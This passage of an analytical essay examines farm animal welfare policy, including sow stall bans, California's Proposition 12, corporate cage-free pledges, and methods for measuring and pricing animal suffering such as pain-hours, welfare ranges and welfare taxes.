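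The pound's rise probably did more damage than any of these. A pound bought about 2.35 German marks in 1996 and about 3.2 in 2000. The Danish and Dutch currencies moved with the mark, so a Danish pig that sold for the same price in kroner became about a quarter cheaper in Britain. Cheaper imported feed offset only part of the difference for British farmers.

The stall ban added much less to their costs. Even on the American farm that Schulz and Hadrich studied, where group housing did unusually badly, the switch raised the cost of a weaned pig by 18 percent. If a weaned pig accounts for a third of the cost of a finished one, the finished pig cost about 6 percent more. The ban may still have hurt farmers more than an increase of that size normally would, because they had to pay for new buildings just when they were losing money on every pig. Some will have closed instead of borrowing to build.

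Other countries' herds also suggest that the ban was a secondary cause. The Dutch herd shrank from about 15 million pigs in 1997 to 11 million in 2003 without a stall ban, after swine fever and a government campaign to reduce manure. Denmark, which supplied much of Britain's imported pork, saw its herd grow over the same period. When the pound fell sharply in 2008, the British herd stopped shrinking but did not recover. This only partly fits the exchange-rate explanation, since closed farms and slaughterhouses don't easily reopen.

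No one can say exactly how much production Britain's ban on sow stalls drove abroad, but the shift would have to be very large to cancel the benefit to sows. Suppose 50 of every 100 British sows lived in stalls before the ban, and the ban moved the production of ten sows to foreign farms that used stalls. The number of sows in stalls would still fall from 50 to ten.

### What California lets shops sell

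Campaigners in California ran into the same problem with Proposition 2, which didn't cover food from other states. A later law extended the proposition's hen rules to all eggs sold in California from 2015. The economists Conner Mullally and Jayson Lusk estimated that by mid-2016 California had about 35 percent fewer hens than it would have had without the new rules.

Proposition 12, which voters approved in 2018, covers sales of pork and veal as well. The Pig Site's *From ballot box to Supreme Court* describes this as the central difference between the two measures. Californians eat about 13 to 15 percent of the country's pork, but the state raises very few pigs, so a rule covering only farms in the state would have helped hardly any sows.

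The law requires at least 24 square feet (2.2 square metres) for each breeding sow, compared with about 14 in a typical gestation crate, and she must be able to turn around. Many group pens built before the law are also too small. A veal calf must have 43 square feet. Hens must be cage-free, with one square foot each in an aviary or one and a half in a single-level barn. Farms may still keep a sow in a farrowing crate from five days before she is due until she stops nursing. The pork rule covers uncooked cuts such as chops, ribs and bacon, but not minced pork, hot dogs or the ham on a frozen pizza.

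The National Pork Producers Council sued, arguing that California was in effect regulating farms in other states. The Supreme Court ruled against the council in May 2023. All nine justices rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it affects business elsewhere. They voted five to four against letting the producers pursue a second argument, that the law's burden on trade between states clearly outweighed its benefits to Californians. Some justices in the majority thought judges had no way to weigh money against a moral benefit, and others thought the producers had not shown a large enough burden.

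In *On Prop 12, read the arguments with eyes wide open*, Humphreys, who speaks for the producers' council, calls this a narrow ruling that left the second argument unresolved. He is right that the justices did not agree on how to weigh such burdens, and that several of them said Congress should decide. But the council lost, and other states can now write similar laws with some confidence.

### Who paid for the sows' extra room

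Full enforcement of California's Proposition 12 for pork began in January 2024. *Updated Evidence on the Impact of Proposition 12 on Pork Prices* (Lwin, Keller and colleagues, 2026) compared shop prices in California and Massachusetts, which has a similar law called Question 3, with prices in a market without such a law. Pork in the two states cost 14.2 cents a pound more than in that market before enforcement and 85.4 cents more over the next two years. The gap grew by 72.7 cents in California and 62.8 cents in Massachusetts.

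In California, prices for pork covered by Proposition 12 rose about 20 percent. Loins rose 32 percent, ribs 22 percent, and shoulders and bacon 16 percent each, according to Pork Business' *Prop 12 Impact*. Californians responded by eating roughly 15 percent less of the covered pork, and the state's share of US retail pork sales fell from 8.5 to 7.1 percent.

These increases are far larger than the cost of the housing. The biggest farm-level estimate, Schulz and Hadrich's $7.86 a pig, comes to about 5 cents a pound, since a pig yields about 150 pounds of meat. Feed Strategy reports that of the extra $403 million shoppers paid, 30 percent was a premium for producers, 16 percent was margin for packers, and the remaining 54 percent was added between the packing plant and the checkout.

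Shops may be taking advantage of customers who can't buy the cheaper product. But keeping compliant meat separate is expensive, as it is with welfare-labeled products, and the cuts sold in California and Massachusetts have to cover the whole pig's share of the cost of giving the sow more room.

UC ANR reported that economists at the University of California thought in 2024 that premiums might shrink once more farms had converted. The premium on loins has fallen from an early estimate of 41 percent, but the average premium has hardly changed in two years.

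The effect on sows is harder to measure than the effect on prices. Pork sold as compliant averaged 5.3 percent of the wholesale volume that packers reported and peaked at 7.2 percent. If the average share also holds for sows, about 320,000 of the roughly 6 million in the United States are on compliant farms. The true figure could be higher, because packers sell some meat from compliant farms as ordinary pork. The Department of Agriculture estimates that 27 percent of producers comply or are still converting, but this counts farms, not sows.

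### The fight in Congress

The Save Our Bacon Act would stop states from setting conditions on the sale of meat from animals raised in other states. California could keep its rules for its own pig farms, so the bill would in effect turn the state's sales rule back into a rule on local production. The bill does not cover hens kept for eggs.

Humphreys argues that one state should not set farming standards for the other 49, whose farmers have no vote in California. According to Sentient, the council and nearly 400 other organisations told Congress that complying can raise the cost of a barn by 25 to 40 percent and the running cost per pig by 15 percent. The House Agriculture Committee says in a fact sheet that a compliant building costs more than $4,500 per sow, and it expects small and medium-sized farms to suffer most.

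The cost to small farms deserves more weight than the complaint that one state is governing the rest. A farmer in Iowa can ignore Proposition 12 if he sells elsewhere, and judging by the wholesale figures, most seem to. But he loses access to a large market, and if his packer decides to supply California, he may find it hard not to comply.

Farmers who have already converted want to keep the law. Brent Hershey, the Pennsylvania producer, told Sentient that a new barn cost him about $800 a sow, and that cutting the herd at another site from 1,400 sows to 1,000 cost about $300 a sow. *‘If the wrong bill passes, I could lose my market’* (Moynihan, 2026) reports that Joe Maxwell, a Missouri pig farmer who co-founded the campaign group Farm Action, gets about 5 percent more for the pigs he sells into California. On a pig worth $180, that premium is $9, which covers even Schulz and Hadrich's estimate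 of the extra cost. Without Proposition 12, he would lose the premium and still have the more expensive barn.

Opponents of the Act also cite a Harvard report listing some 600 state laws that it could affect, including rules to control animal disease. Humphreys replies that the report describes only possible effects, and that the bill covers the raising and breeding of livestock, not their movement. His objection to the number is fair, since nobody knows how courts would read the bill.

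The House passed the Act as part of its farm bill, the law that sets American farm and food-aid policy, by 224 votes to 200 on 30 April 2026. In June Roger Marshall, a Republican senator from Kansas, withdrew his support for the Senate's version (Chipman, *Marshall pulls support for bill to end California's Prop 12*). The Senate Agriculture Committee left the provision out of its own farm bill. The committee rejected that bill by 11 votes to 10 in August because of a dispute over food aid, according to the Office of Senator Cindy Hyde-Smith, and passed it by 12 to 11 on 16 September.

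The November elections gave Democrats control of both chambers from January, so Republicans had only a few weeks to finish the bill. In early December the chairman of the House committee, G.T. Thompson, still insisted on some version of the provision, while other House Republicans warned that it could keep the whole bill from passing, according to SEJ's *House Republicans Say Save Our Bacon Push Could Tank Farm Bill Talks* (2026). On 6 December the leaders of the two committees released an agreed text and urged Congress to pass it by the end of the year, according to Reuters' *US lawmakers agree on farm bill text* (2026).

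Humane World for Animals' *Major victory* announces that the Save Our Bacon Act has been defeated. The group has campaigned against the act for years, and its announcement is weaker evidence than a vote. Neither chamber had voted on the agreed text when the committees released it, and the text needs 60 votes to pass the Senate.

In July 2025 the federal government separately sued California over its egg standards, arguing that federal egg inspection law overrides them and that they had made eggs more expensive. A judge had dismissed the case by October 2026, according to Humane World for Animals' *Judge dismisses Trump administration’s lawsuit on cage-free eggs*.

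Fifteen states now have some law against close confinement, according to Amundson and Block (2026), who both work for the campaign. Some of these laws cover only farms inside the state. States can also suspend them, as Nevada did with its cage-free rule for 120 days in early 2025 because bird flu had made eggs scarce.

### How campaigners win a pledge

A company can have much the same effect as a state ban by refusing to buy eggs from caged hens, wherever the hens are kept. A large restaurant chain buys from dozens of farms in many states, and its purchasing rules don't have to be upheld in court.

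Campaigners pick one company at a time and usually begin with a private letter asking it to commit to a date. If it refuses, they publish footage from farms, buy advertisements that use its logo, protest outside its restaurants and contact its directors. They often stop as soon as it signs.

A chain that uses 100 million eggs a year would pay about $2 million more annually if cage-free eggs cost an extra 24 cents a dozen. A company with a billion dollars in sales may well prefer paying that to spending a year with its name next to pictures of dead hens. Each pledge also makes the next one easier to win, because a chain gives up less by signing when its rivals have already signed. McDonald's pledged in September 2015 to stop using eggs from caged hens in the United States and Canada within ten years, and most of the large American grocers and restaurant chains followed within about a year.

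Pledges also help farmers finance buildings that last decades. A farmer can borrow more easily for an aviary if most large buyers have said they will stop buying eggs from caged hens.

### Pledges kept and pledges dropped

The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of groups that campaign against cages, finds that companies have met about nine in ten of the cage-free pledges due by 2024. That is better than one might expect of promises no court enforces, but the figure comes from campaigners and is based on the number of companies, not eggs. McDonald's finished its American changeover by 2024, ahead of its deadline. Many of the largest grocers had set their deadlines for 2025.

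About 47 percent of American hens were cage-free in 2025, up from under a tenth a decade earlier. This was still well short of the 70 percent or so, or more, that the Department of Agriculture had estimated would be needed to meet every American pledge. Kroger, one of the country's largest grocers, replaced its original goal with one of about 70 percent cage-free eggs by 2030. Grocers have blamed shortages and customers who choose cheaper eggs. Restaurants don't have the same problem with customers' choices, since few diners ask what kind of eggs are in their food.

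State laws can explain only part of the rise. Around 23 percent of Americans live in states, led by California, that ban the sale of most eggs from caged hens. If they eat as many eggs per person as other Americans, those laws account for about half of the cage-free flock. Most of the rest must be due to pledges and to shoppers who choose cage-free or organic eggs.

Companies have been less faithful to pledges that cost more to keep. In 2012 McDonald's and dozens of other American companies promised to stop buying pork from farms that use gestation crates. Many later reinterpreted the promise to allow crates until a vet confirms that the sow is pregnant, which can mean several weeks in a crate each time she is bred. In 2022 the investor Carl Icahn tried to put two directors on McDonald's board over the issue, but won only about 1 percent of the vote.

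More than 200 companies in the United States made a broiler welfare pledge that includes switching to slower-growing breeds. Most set a 2024 deadline, and few have come close to meeting the pledge. KFC dropped its British pledge on breeds in 2024. Changing the breed raises the cost of chicken, which is most of what KFC sells, while a pledge on eggs affects only a small part of what most restaurants buy. A company that breaks a pledge risks another campaign, but campaigners can't run hundreds of campaigns at once.

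### Cages in the European Union and Britain

In the European Union about 62 percent of hens were cage-free in 2025. Nearly all the others live in the furnished cages that remained legal after 2012. In 2020 organisers submitted a petition to end all cages for farm animals, with about 1.4 million valid signatures. The European Commission promised in 2021 to propose a law by the end of 2023. It missed that date, and the organisers took it to court. The Commission consulted on new rules in 2025 and planned a proposal for the end of 2026. The European Parliament and the member states must still agree to any proposal, and farmers would then probably have years to comply.

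Austria has already ended furnished cages for hens, Germany has set dates for doing so, and the Czech Republic's ban takes effect in 2027. These rules apply only to production, and eggs cross borders freely within the single market, so farmers in these countries can be undercut by imports, as British pig farmers were. They have more protection than the pig farmers did because many of their supermarkets no longer stock eggs from caged hens, whatever country the eggs come from. That protection is weaker for egg powder and liquid egg sold to food manufacturers, whose customers never see the egg.

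Britain still allows furnished cages, which house about a fifth of its hens. The government promised in December 2025 to move away from them and from farrowing crates, and then consulted on an end date in the early 2030s for the cages. Most British supermarkets had already agreed to stop selling eggs from caged hens by 2025. Egg producers want any ban to cover imports, and the history of the stall ban supports that demand.

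### Whether this is the market working

A defender of markets could count corporate pledges as a market success. No law forces a restaurant chain to change which eggs it buys. It signs a pledge to protect its brand, which is valuable only because customers have money to spend. On this view, campaigners supply information, and companies respond to what their customers would want if they knew more.

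Companies seldom signed pledges because shoppers were leaving, so that account fits only some of the facts. Most of their customers were still buying the cheapest eggs, and the American egg industry had no plans to give up cages until campaigners began to win pledges and laws. A pledge also takes the cheaper egg away from people who would have chosen it. Most of them may approve, since people vote for rules they don't follow when they shop, but the company doesn't learn this from its sales.

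Groups working against factory farming spend less than $300 million a year worldwide. Keeping the hens that have left American cages since 2015 in aviaries costs more than $600 million a year more than caging them would, assuming the farm costs above and a flock of about 300 million. Donors could not have paid for the aviaries directly. They funded campaigns and ballot measures instead, and food companies and their customers now cover the extra cost.

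Once a ban or pledge binds every seller, prices and contracts determine which farms convert and how cheaply, and markets handle this well. The decision to convert came mostly from voters and campaigners, who acted on behalf of animals that could not pay and did so without having to buy eggs themselves. Which animals benefit therefore depends on which ones people campaign for. Laying hens have received by far the most attention, partly because cages are easy to photograph and cheap to replace. Farmed fish outnumber hens many times over, but hardly any companies have pledged to change how fish live.

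## Measuring what the animals lose

Hens can't describe life in a cage, but they can choose between two places and work to reach the one they prefer. The British biologist Marian Dawkins began using such choices as evidence about welfare in the 1970s.

### What animals will work for

Dawkins (1977), in *Do hens suffer in battery cages?*, gave hens continuous access to a commercial battery cage and a large indoor pen. They showed no preference, perhaps because the two were too much alike. Hens clearly preferred an outdoor run to a cage, but Dawkins found that birds accustomed to cages preferred the run only once it had become familiar, so a hen's first choice may reflect what she is used to.

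A preference also doesn't show how much something matters to an animal. In *Battery hens name their price* (1983), Dawkins tested whether hens would give up food for litter, which they use for scratching and dustbathing. They could have litter without food or a wire floor with food. In one experiment, they made a single quick choice after going without food for different lengths of time. In the other, Dawkins watched their choices over longer periods and varied the time they had, which served as their income. People spend a larger share of their income on necessities when it falls, so hens with less time should have spent a larger share of it on litter if litter was a necessity. Neither experiment gave evidence that it was, though Dawkins called the results preliminary.

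Later researchers made animals pay in effort. An animal might have to press a lever ten times for a reward, then fifteen, then thirty. The measure comes from economics:

elasticity = percentage change in rewards obtained / percentage change in presses per reward

Suppose the number of presses required for each reward rises by half, from 10 to 15. If a pig now earns 27 portions of food a day instead of 30, the elasticity is −0.2, and economists call its demand for food inelastic. If its visits to another pig fall from 30 to 12, the elasticity is −1.2. These figures are invented, but when Lindsay Matthews and Jan Ladewig had pigs press a plate with their snouts, demand for food did fall less than demand for company. Dawkins (1990) argues in *From an animal's point of view* that an animal very likely suffers without the things it keeps working for as the work required increases.

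Hens will work to reach a nest. India Environment Portal's *A case for the conscious chicken* describes hens that eventually had to peck a key 50 times to enter a nest box. In experiments by Jonathan Cooper and Michael Appleby, hens about to lay pushed at least as hard against a door to reach a nest as they did to reach food after four hours without it.

*A theoretical comparison of the consumer surplus and the elasticities of demand* (Kirkden, Edwards and Broom, 2003) points out that elasticity can hide how hard an animal works. Suppose that when the effort required for each visit doubles, a hen cuts her visits to a perch from 10 to 5 and her visits to litter from 100 to 50. The elasticities are equal, although she works ten times as hard for litter. The paper examines an alternative called consumer surplus, which adds up how much more effort she would have made for each visit than it required.

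Even a careful measurement of an animal's demand can mislead. A hen wants a nest for only an hour or so before she lays, so an afternoon experiment could miss that demand. Animals also choose without weighing later harm. The parents of broilers would overeat if farmers let them, and a hen that picks an aviary doesn't know that she may break her keel there. Dusel and Wieck (2025), in *Animal welfare in non-anthropocentric cost-benefit analysis and social welfare functions*, think researchers could correct for animals' self-harming preferences, as they do for smoking in people, but nobody has yet done so.

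These experiments are the best evidence of what animals want, but they compare only two things at a time, while a farm changes dozens of things at once.

### Scoring a farm

A welfare index combines many features of a farm into one number. The Dutch researcher Marc Bracke and his colleagues published a well-known example for pregnant sows in 2002. Their computer model takes a description of the housing and management, covering 37 features such as space, social contact and rooting material, and produces a score from 0 to 10. In simplified form:

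score = sum of (weight × feature score) / sum of weights

The model weights each housing feature using published research. A feature counts for more if studies show, for instance, that sows without it fall ill, fight or bite the bars for hours. Stalls and tethers scored near the bottom, and the model's scores agreed closely with those pig experts gave the same systems. This agreement shows that the model can reproduce expert opinion, but the experts could be wrong.

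An average also lets a good feature make up for a terrible one. Suppose an index scores housing on two features, safety from other sows and freedom to move. A crate gets 10 for safety and 0 for movement, and a group pen gets 4 and 8. With equal weights, the pen averages 6 and the crate 5. If safety counts double, the crate averages 6.7 and the pen 5.3, even though a sow in the crate can't turn around.

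Farms that do better on one welfare feature often do better on many others, so the weights matter less. Researchers who scored British pig farms in several ways found that the rankings broadly agreed, with woodland and organic systems near the top. Expert panels also assess welfare for governments. One that reported to New Zealand's Ministry for Primary Industries found that farrowing crates carried the highest risk of moderate or severe harm, even though the panel included a pork industry representative.

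A ranking is enough for choosing between two barns, but it can't show whether moving from 2 to 4 helps a sow as much as moving from 6 to 8. A score of 5 also doesn't mean that her life is neutral.

### Hours in pain

The Welfare Footprint Institute, a research organisation, measures welfare in time. Its researchers list the main harms in a type of housing, then estimate how long each harm lasts, how strong the pain is at each stage, and what share of animals it affects. If a condition causes ten hours of pain and 70 percent of hens get it, the average hen has seven hours. "Pain" here means any bad feeling, including hunger and frustration, and has four levels:

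- **Annoying** pain is easy to ignore most of the time and doesn't change what the animal does.
- **Hurtful** pain is on the animal's mind most of the time. It still eats and forages, but less, and it doesn't play or dustbathe.
- **Disabling** pain is continuously distressing and rules out any enjoyment.
- **Excruciating** pain, such as that of severe burns, is unbearable even for seconds.

Welfare Footprint Institute's *The Better Chicken Commitment* gives the following estimates of the pain that three reforms would prevent over an animal's life.

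| Pain prevented per animal | Hen in an aviary instead of a cage | Slower-growing broiler | Mother of slower-growing broilers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excruciating | – | 25 seconds (5 to 45) | – |
| Disabling | 275 hours (180 to 370) | 33 hours (13 to 53) | 1,800 hours (1,700 to 1,900) |
| Hurtful | 2,313 hours (1,200 to 3,400) | 79 hours (−99 to 260) | 2,700 hours (2,400 to 3,100) |

A modern hen lays about 320 eggs. On these figures, each egg from a caged hen involves about 50 more minutes of Disabling pain and seven more hours of Hurtful pain than an egg from an aviary hen.

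The harms counted in the hens' figures include broken keels, pecking wounds, abdominal infection (the leading cause of death), and frustration at being unable to nest or perch. Aviaries don't reduce all of these harms. In Matthews and Sumner's American trial, many more hens died in the aviary than in the cages. Moving a hen from a furnished cage to an aviary spares her many Hurtful hours but no reported Disabling ones. Furnished cages have nests and perches, so the lack of these in a bare cage probably accounts for most of the 275 hours.

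The case for aviaries therefore depends a good deal on how bad it is for a hen to want a nest and not have one. The door experiments suggest that it is bad, but they can't show whether it counts as Hurtful or Disabling. Someone who thinks injuries are far worse than frustration could still doubt that aviaries are better, but would have to discount more than 2,000 Hurtful hours as well as the Disabling ones.

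The totals also seem to count some hours more than once. By these totals, an aviary spares a hen over 7,200 hours of pain, including about 4,645 hours of Annoying pain, but she is awake for only about 6,700 hours during 60 weeks of laying with 16 hours of light a day. A hen can be frustrated and have a broken keel at the same time, and adding up the harms separately counts those hours twice.

For broilers, the Institute compared a bird that reaches 2.5 kilograms in 42 days with one that takes 56. It estimates that the slower bird has 66 percent less Disabling pain, even though it lives two weeks longer. That implies a fall from about 50 hours to 17, mostly because fewer of the slower birds go lame, and those that do go lame later. The range for the reduction in Hurtful pain includes zero, so the slower bird may have no less of that.

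The Institute calls these figures minimums because they leave out sores, infections and muscle disease, which are more common in fast-growing birds. According to Sentient Media, *The Welfare Footprint Framework can help balance animal welfare with other food* (Schuck-Paim, Alonso and colleagues, 2025) estimates that switching breeds could prevent 15 to 100 hours of suffering per bird. But the lameness figures for slower-growing breeds come from experiments, because nobody has published a full survey of their gait on commercial farms. Switching would prevent less suffering on farms like those in the Redbro comparison, where few birds of either breed walked badly.

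The broilers' mothers have the largest numbers in the table because of their hunger. Each mother has well over a hundred chicks, so her 1,800 hours come to perhaps 13 for each broiler sold, on top of the broiler's own 33.

Adding the rows requires deciding how much worse each level of pain is than the one below it. The 25 seconds of Excruciating pain that a slower-growing broiler avoids would matter as much as the 33 hours of Disabling pain only if Excruciating pain were about 4,750 times as bad. Some people who work with these estimates use higher ratios, and others refuse to add the rows at all.

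The Welfare Footprint Institute's *Frequently asked questions* accepts that feelings cannot be measured directly. Browning, in *Assessing Measures of Animal Welfare*, warns that the numbers people use for suffering usually come from subjective and unreliable processes. That criticism also applies to the Institute's estimates of hours in pain, because researchers have to judge which level a lame bird's pain belongs to. But they publish each judgement, and anyone who disagrees can change it on the Institute's website and see how the total changes, which is harder to do with an index score.

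### Comparing a chicken with a person

An hour of Disabling pain may not be equally bad for a chicken, a carp and a human. A welfare range is an estimate of the span between the best and worst experiences a species can have, relative to the same span in humans. If chickens had a range of 0.5, their worst pain would be half as intense as the worst human pain, assuming that each species' best and worst experiences are equally far from neutral.

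Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, published the most widely used estimates in 2023. Its team reviewed research on more than 90 traits that might be linked to how strongly an animal feels, such as learning from punishment, caring for young or showing signs of anxiety, and combined several methods of turning the results into a number. The team also adjusted for how fast each species can see a light flicker, which may indicate how much an animal experiences in a second, and lowered each figure to account for the chance that the species feels nothing.

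| Species | Low estimate (5th percentile) | Middle estimate | High estimate (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pigs | 0.005 | 0.515 | 1.031 |
| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 |

These figures compare the intensity of feelings at a given moment. People also live much longer than chickens, so the figures don't mean that three chickens are worth one person.

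Rethink Priorities explains how to use the figures with an invented case in which a caged hen is half as badly off as a hen can be and an uncaged hen is a quarter as badly off. Each year out of the cage then improves her welfare by a quarter of the distance between neutral and the worst a hen can experience. Under the middle estimate, that improvement equals 0.25 × 0.332, or 0.083, of a year of healthy human life, so uncaging 12 hens for a year would do as much good as one year of healthy human life. It would take five hens under the high estimate and 2,000 under the low one.

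The small number used to weight each fish can greatly change the total. If 100 billion farmed fish are alive at one time and all resemble carp, the middle estimates give them about as much weight as 27 billion chickens, which is more chickens than the world's farms hold, while the low estimate gives them no weight.

Dusel and Wieck list studies that infer a chicken's capacity from its number of neurons. Two of these studies put it below 0.004, about a hundredth of the Rethink Priorities figure. Neuron counts are easy to check, but many neurons may have nothing to do with feeling, as Brobin (2026) points out in *Reasons To Be Skeptical Of Rethink Priorities's Moral Weights Project*.

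Brobin mainly criticizes the model that contributes most to the estimates, which adds up the traits each species has. It treats a trait as present or absent, so a shrimp and a bonobo can both count as social. An animal that few scientists have studied scores low for that reason alone. And if some traits multiply each other's effects, adding them gives the wrong total. Dusel and Wieck report a deeper objection, that a trait may matter to one species and not to another. A solitary animal doesn't suffer from having no companions, and judging people by a dog's sense of smell would wrongly suggest that they are badly deprived.

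Bob Fischer, the philosopher who led the project, agreed with Brobin's list and called the models toy models that no one should trust on their own. He added that better research would probably raise the figures for fish, while grading traits by degree would lower some others. The book that followed the project gives carp an average of 0.24, nearly three times the earlier median.

In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer stands by a looser claim, that many farmed animals can probably have pains not much less intense than human ones. He argues that pain evolved to serve much the same function in all vertebrates, so anyone who thinks a chicken's pain is a hundred times weaker should have a reason. That seems a fair starting point, but it is an assumption about the burden of proof, and it contributes more to the 0.332 figure than the list of traits does. The figure also rests on the assumption that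 only feelings count as welfare. Rethink Priorities thinks that dropping this second assumption could cut the animals' figures by about two thirds.

### Whether these lives are worth living

All these methods compare one life with another, but they don't show whether a farmed animal's life is good or bad overall. No preference test can show this, because a hen can't choose never to have hatched. Her continued eating doesn't show that her life is good, since hunger would make her eat even if she were miserable.

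People who think many of these lives are good point out that farms feed the animals and keep predators away. Most wild birds die within weeks of hatching. In a 2011 book with Lusk, F. Bailey Norwood scored the lives of American farm animals from −10 to 10. He gave beef cattle 6, broilers 3 and caged hens −8, but thought a cage-free barn would raise the hens' score to 2.

The hours in pain are the best evidence on the other side. The Institute's percentages imply that a fast-growing broiler spends about 380 hours in Hurtful or Disabling pain. That is roughly half its waking life, even if some of those hours overlap, and the list of harms is incomplete. To have a good life overall, the bird would need a lot of pleasure in the remaining hours, and a bare shed offers few sources of it. But the estimates count only bad feelings. A chicken resting in a warm flock may be content, or it may feel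 little either way. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng suggested in 1995 that animals feel neutral most of the time, because good and bad feelings use a lot of energy.

The case that farmed animals have bad lives is strongest for caged hens, crated sows and the hungry parents of broilers, and weakest for cattle that spend most of their lives on grass. Norwood's score of 3 for broilers seems too high given how many of them are in pain. There is too little evidence to make even a rough guess about most farmed fish.

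The answer matters because total welfare is the number of animals multiplied by their average welfare. Suppose there are 1,000 hens. One policy cuts their number by a fifth, and another improves each hen's life by one point on a scale like Norwood's.

| Average welfare per hen | Gain from 20% fewer hens | Gain from better conditions |
|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1,600 | 1,000 |
| −2 | 400 | 1,000 |
| 3 | −600 | 1,000 |

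If the hens' lives are very bad, persuading people to eat fewer eggs does more good than improving the hens' housing. If their lives are only slightly bad, better housing does more good. If their lives are good, having fewer hens makes things worse, and by the same reasoning people ought to eat more eggs, an argument philosophers call the logic of the larder.

Many people find that conclusion absurd, and there are several ways to avoid it. Some economists assume that farm animals' welfare is never above zero. Dusel and Wieck report that two such studies chose this scale partly to avoid the conclusion, but that motive is not evidence about how the animals feel. The philosopher Tatjana Višak argues that an animal that never exists loses nothing, so creating happy hens does not benefit them. This avoids the conclusion, but it also implies that creating a miserable hen does her no harm, which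 is harder to believe. Another approach counts a life as adding to the total only if it is well above neutral, which would rule out breeding hens whose lives are barely good.

Someone who thinks it wrong to kill a healthy animal for food can reject the larder argument without these measurements, because on that view a pleasant life wouldn't justify the slaughter. But the table still applies when that person decides whether to spend a donation on better housing or on persuading people to give up meat.

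Better housing is better than doing nothing in every row. It also raises the price of eggs, so people buy somewhat fewer of them and farms keep fewer hens. Keeping fewer hens is a further gain if hens in aviaries still have bad lives, or a small loss that partly offsets the improvement if their lives have become good.

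## Putting a price on the animals' losses

A farmer can price an aviary in dollars, but measures of welfare come in hours of pain or points on a scale. To compare the two, economists have tried to put a money value on what animals lose. They have two separate amounts to estimate, what people would pay to have hens treated better and how much a hen loses by living in a cage. If everyone's income doubled, people would probably offer more to end cages, although life in a cage would be no worse.

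### What people say they would pay

Lusk and Norwood cite a 2003 study by Bennett and Blaney, who surveyed 591 British households by post. On average, the households said they would accept a 30 percent rise in egg prices to phase out cages, which is more than a switch to aviaries would require. Eggs cost roughly 21 to 36 percent more to produce in aviaries than in cages, but farm costs make up at most about half the shop price, so shop prices would need to rise by 10 to 18 percent.

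When researchers ask people what they would pay for better animal welfare, the wording of the question affects the answers, as does the fact that nobody has to pay. People who eat no eggs can't express concern for hens by answering a question about egg prices, so some researchers have asked about total food bills or taxes instead. Dusel and Wieck add that an answer can mix concern for animals with a belief that higher-welfare food tastes better, and even with concern for other people.

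Combining many surveys doesn't remove these biases. In a 2017 meta-analysis of 54 studies, Beth Clark and her colleagues found that people were willing to pay a small amount for farm animal welfare, and that the amount varied by species and region.

Even honest answers would show only how much people care. Someone who believes that most hens live outdoors may offer no money to end cages, but that belief does not reduce the caged hens' losses.

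### What a hen would pay in feed

Lusk and Norwood suggest a way to price the hen's own loss. Experimenters can find out how much food an animal will give up for something else it wants, and food has a market price. If an experiment measures effort, the calculation is:

value of the item = (effort for the item / effort for a portion of food) × price of the portion

Suppose a pig will press a plate 30 times to reach another pig and 10 times for a portion of food that costs 2 cents. Contact with the other pig is then worth 6 cents to it.

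The same method, which in effect treats a hen's feed as her income, could put a price on leaving a cage. At the feed cost that Matthews and Sumner found, a hen laying 22 dozen eggs eats about $9.35 worth of feed a year. If she would give up a tenth of it to live in an aviary, the move is worth 94 cents a year to her, but it costs the farmer about $5.35. She would have to give up 57 percent of her feed to cover that cost, and she would starve.

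Her loss would also look smaller whenever corn became cheaper, even if her cage stayed the same. Lusk and Norwood think an extra dollar is worth more to an animal than to a person, since $100 would do little for a middle-class shopper but a lot for a pig. If each of the hen's dollars counted as ten, her 94 cents would justify the aviary. But the experiment can't show whether ten is the right number. According to Dusel and Wieck, nobody has yet applied the method to real data.

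Leitzel and Shaikh point out that cost-benefit analysis also favours whatever housing a hen already has. It measures a gain by what the winner would pay, and a loss by what the loser would have to receive to accept it. A caged hen can't pay for an aviary, so moving her to one fails the cost-benefit test. But if she already lived in an aviary, a farmer who wanted to cage her would have to compensate her, and extra feed might never be enough because she can eat only so much. Caging her would probably fail too. Had economists counted animals this way before factory farming spread, the same bias would have worked against cages.

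### Whether the hens could compensate people

In Lusk and Norwood's Proposition 2 example, a ban on cages gives the hens $100 million a year and people $25 million through sympathy, but costs people $75 million. If the hens hand over T million dollars in compensation, people receive T but lose some of their sympathetic gain:

people's net gain = T − 75 + 0.25 × (100 − T) = 0.75T − 50

Both sides therefore come out ahead with any transfer between about $67 million and $100 million.

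Compensation fails if the hens gain less than the ban costs. Suppose they gain only $65 million. People's sympathy is then worth about $16 million, so the ban comes out $6 million ahead in total. But if the hens handed over their whole gain, people would still be $10 million short, and the value of their sympathy would be gone because the hens would be no better off. The ban comes out ahead only because the hens' gain counts twice, once for them and once for the people who are glad about it.

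Lusk and Norwood recommend leaving sympathy out of an analysis that already counts the animals directly. Dusel and Wieck report the opposing view that sympathy is a real part of human welfare, and that a policy can be worthwhile even if compensation is impossible. That seems the better approach when nobody intends the hens to cover the policy's cost. The analyst should still check whether farmers would recover the cost of extra space by buying cheaper feed, because the hens would then be covering it through a worse diet.

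### A tax equal to the harm

Some economists add animals' welfare directly to people's and calculate what tax on meat would follow. Espinosa and Treich (2024), in *The Animal-Welfare Levy*, start with a shopper who ignores the animals. He buys chickens until the last one is worth only what it costs to produce, *c*. If a chicken's life has a value of *v* to the chicken, society's total is:

total welfare = shopper's benefit from n chickens − cn + vn

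This total is highest when the last chicken the shopper buys is worth c − v to him. A tax of −v per bird leads him to buy that number. The tax is €34 if a chicken's life counts as a loss of €34, and it becomes a subsidy if the chicken's life is good.

Espinosa and Treich estimate *v* from how badly a farm violates five freedoms, such as freedom from pain and freedom to behave normally. Each freedom gets 0 to 4 points, so the worst possible total is 20. Beyond some threshold, life is worse than not existing:

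daily score = (threshold − points) / threshold

value of a life = human value of a healthy day × species weight × sum of daily scores

They value a healthy human day at €402, based on a French figure of €147,000 a year. They give a chicken a weight of 1/285 relative to a human, based on the number of neurons in the parts of the brain linked to thinking. They set the threshold at 10 points, the median answer when they asked a British sample at what point an animal's life is no longer worth living. The median answer was 7 when they asked at what point its overall welfare becomes negative.

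An ordinary French broiler gets 16 points on the farm: one for a monotonous diet, three for distress, and four each for discomfort, pain and being unable to behave normally. With a threshold of 10, its daily score is −0.6, or a loss of about 85 cents a day. Over about 40 days, the total loss is about €34, for a bird that sold for around €3. With a threshold of 7, the total loss is €73.

| Tax in euros per kg of meat | Threshold 10 | Threshold 7 | Threshold 10, Rethink Priorities' weights |
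|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 13.58 | 29.03 | 1,432 |
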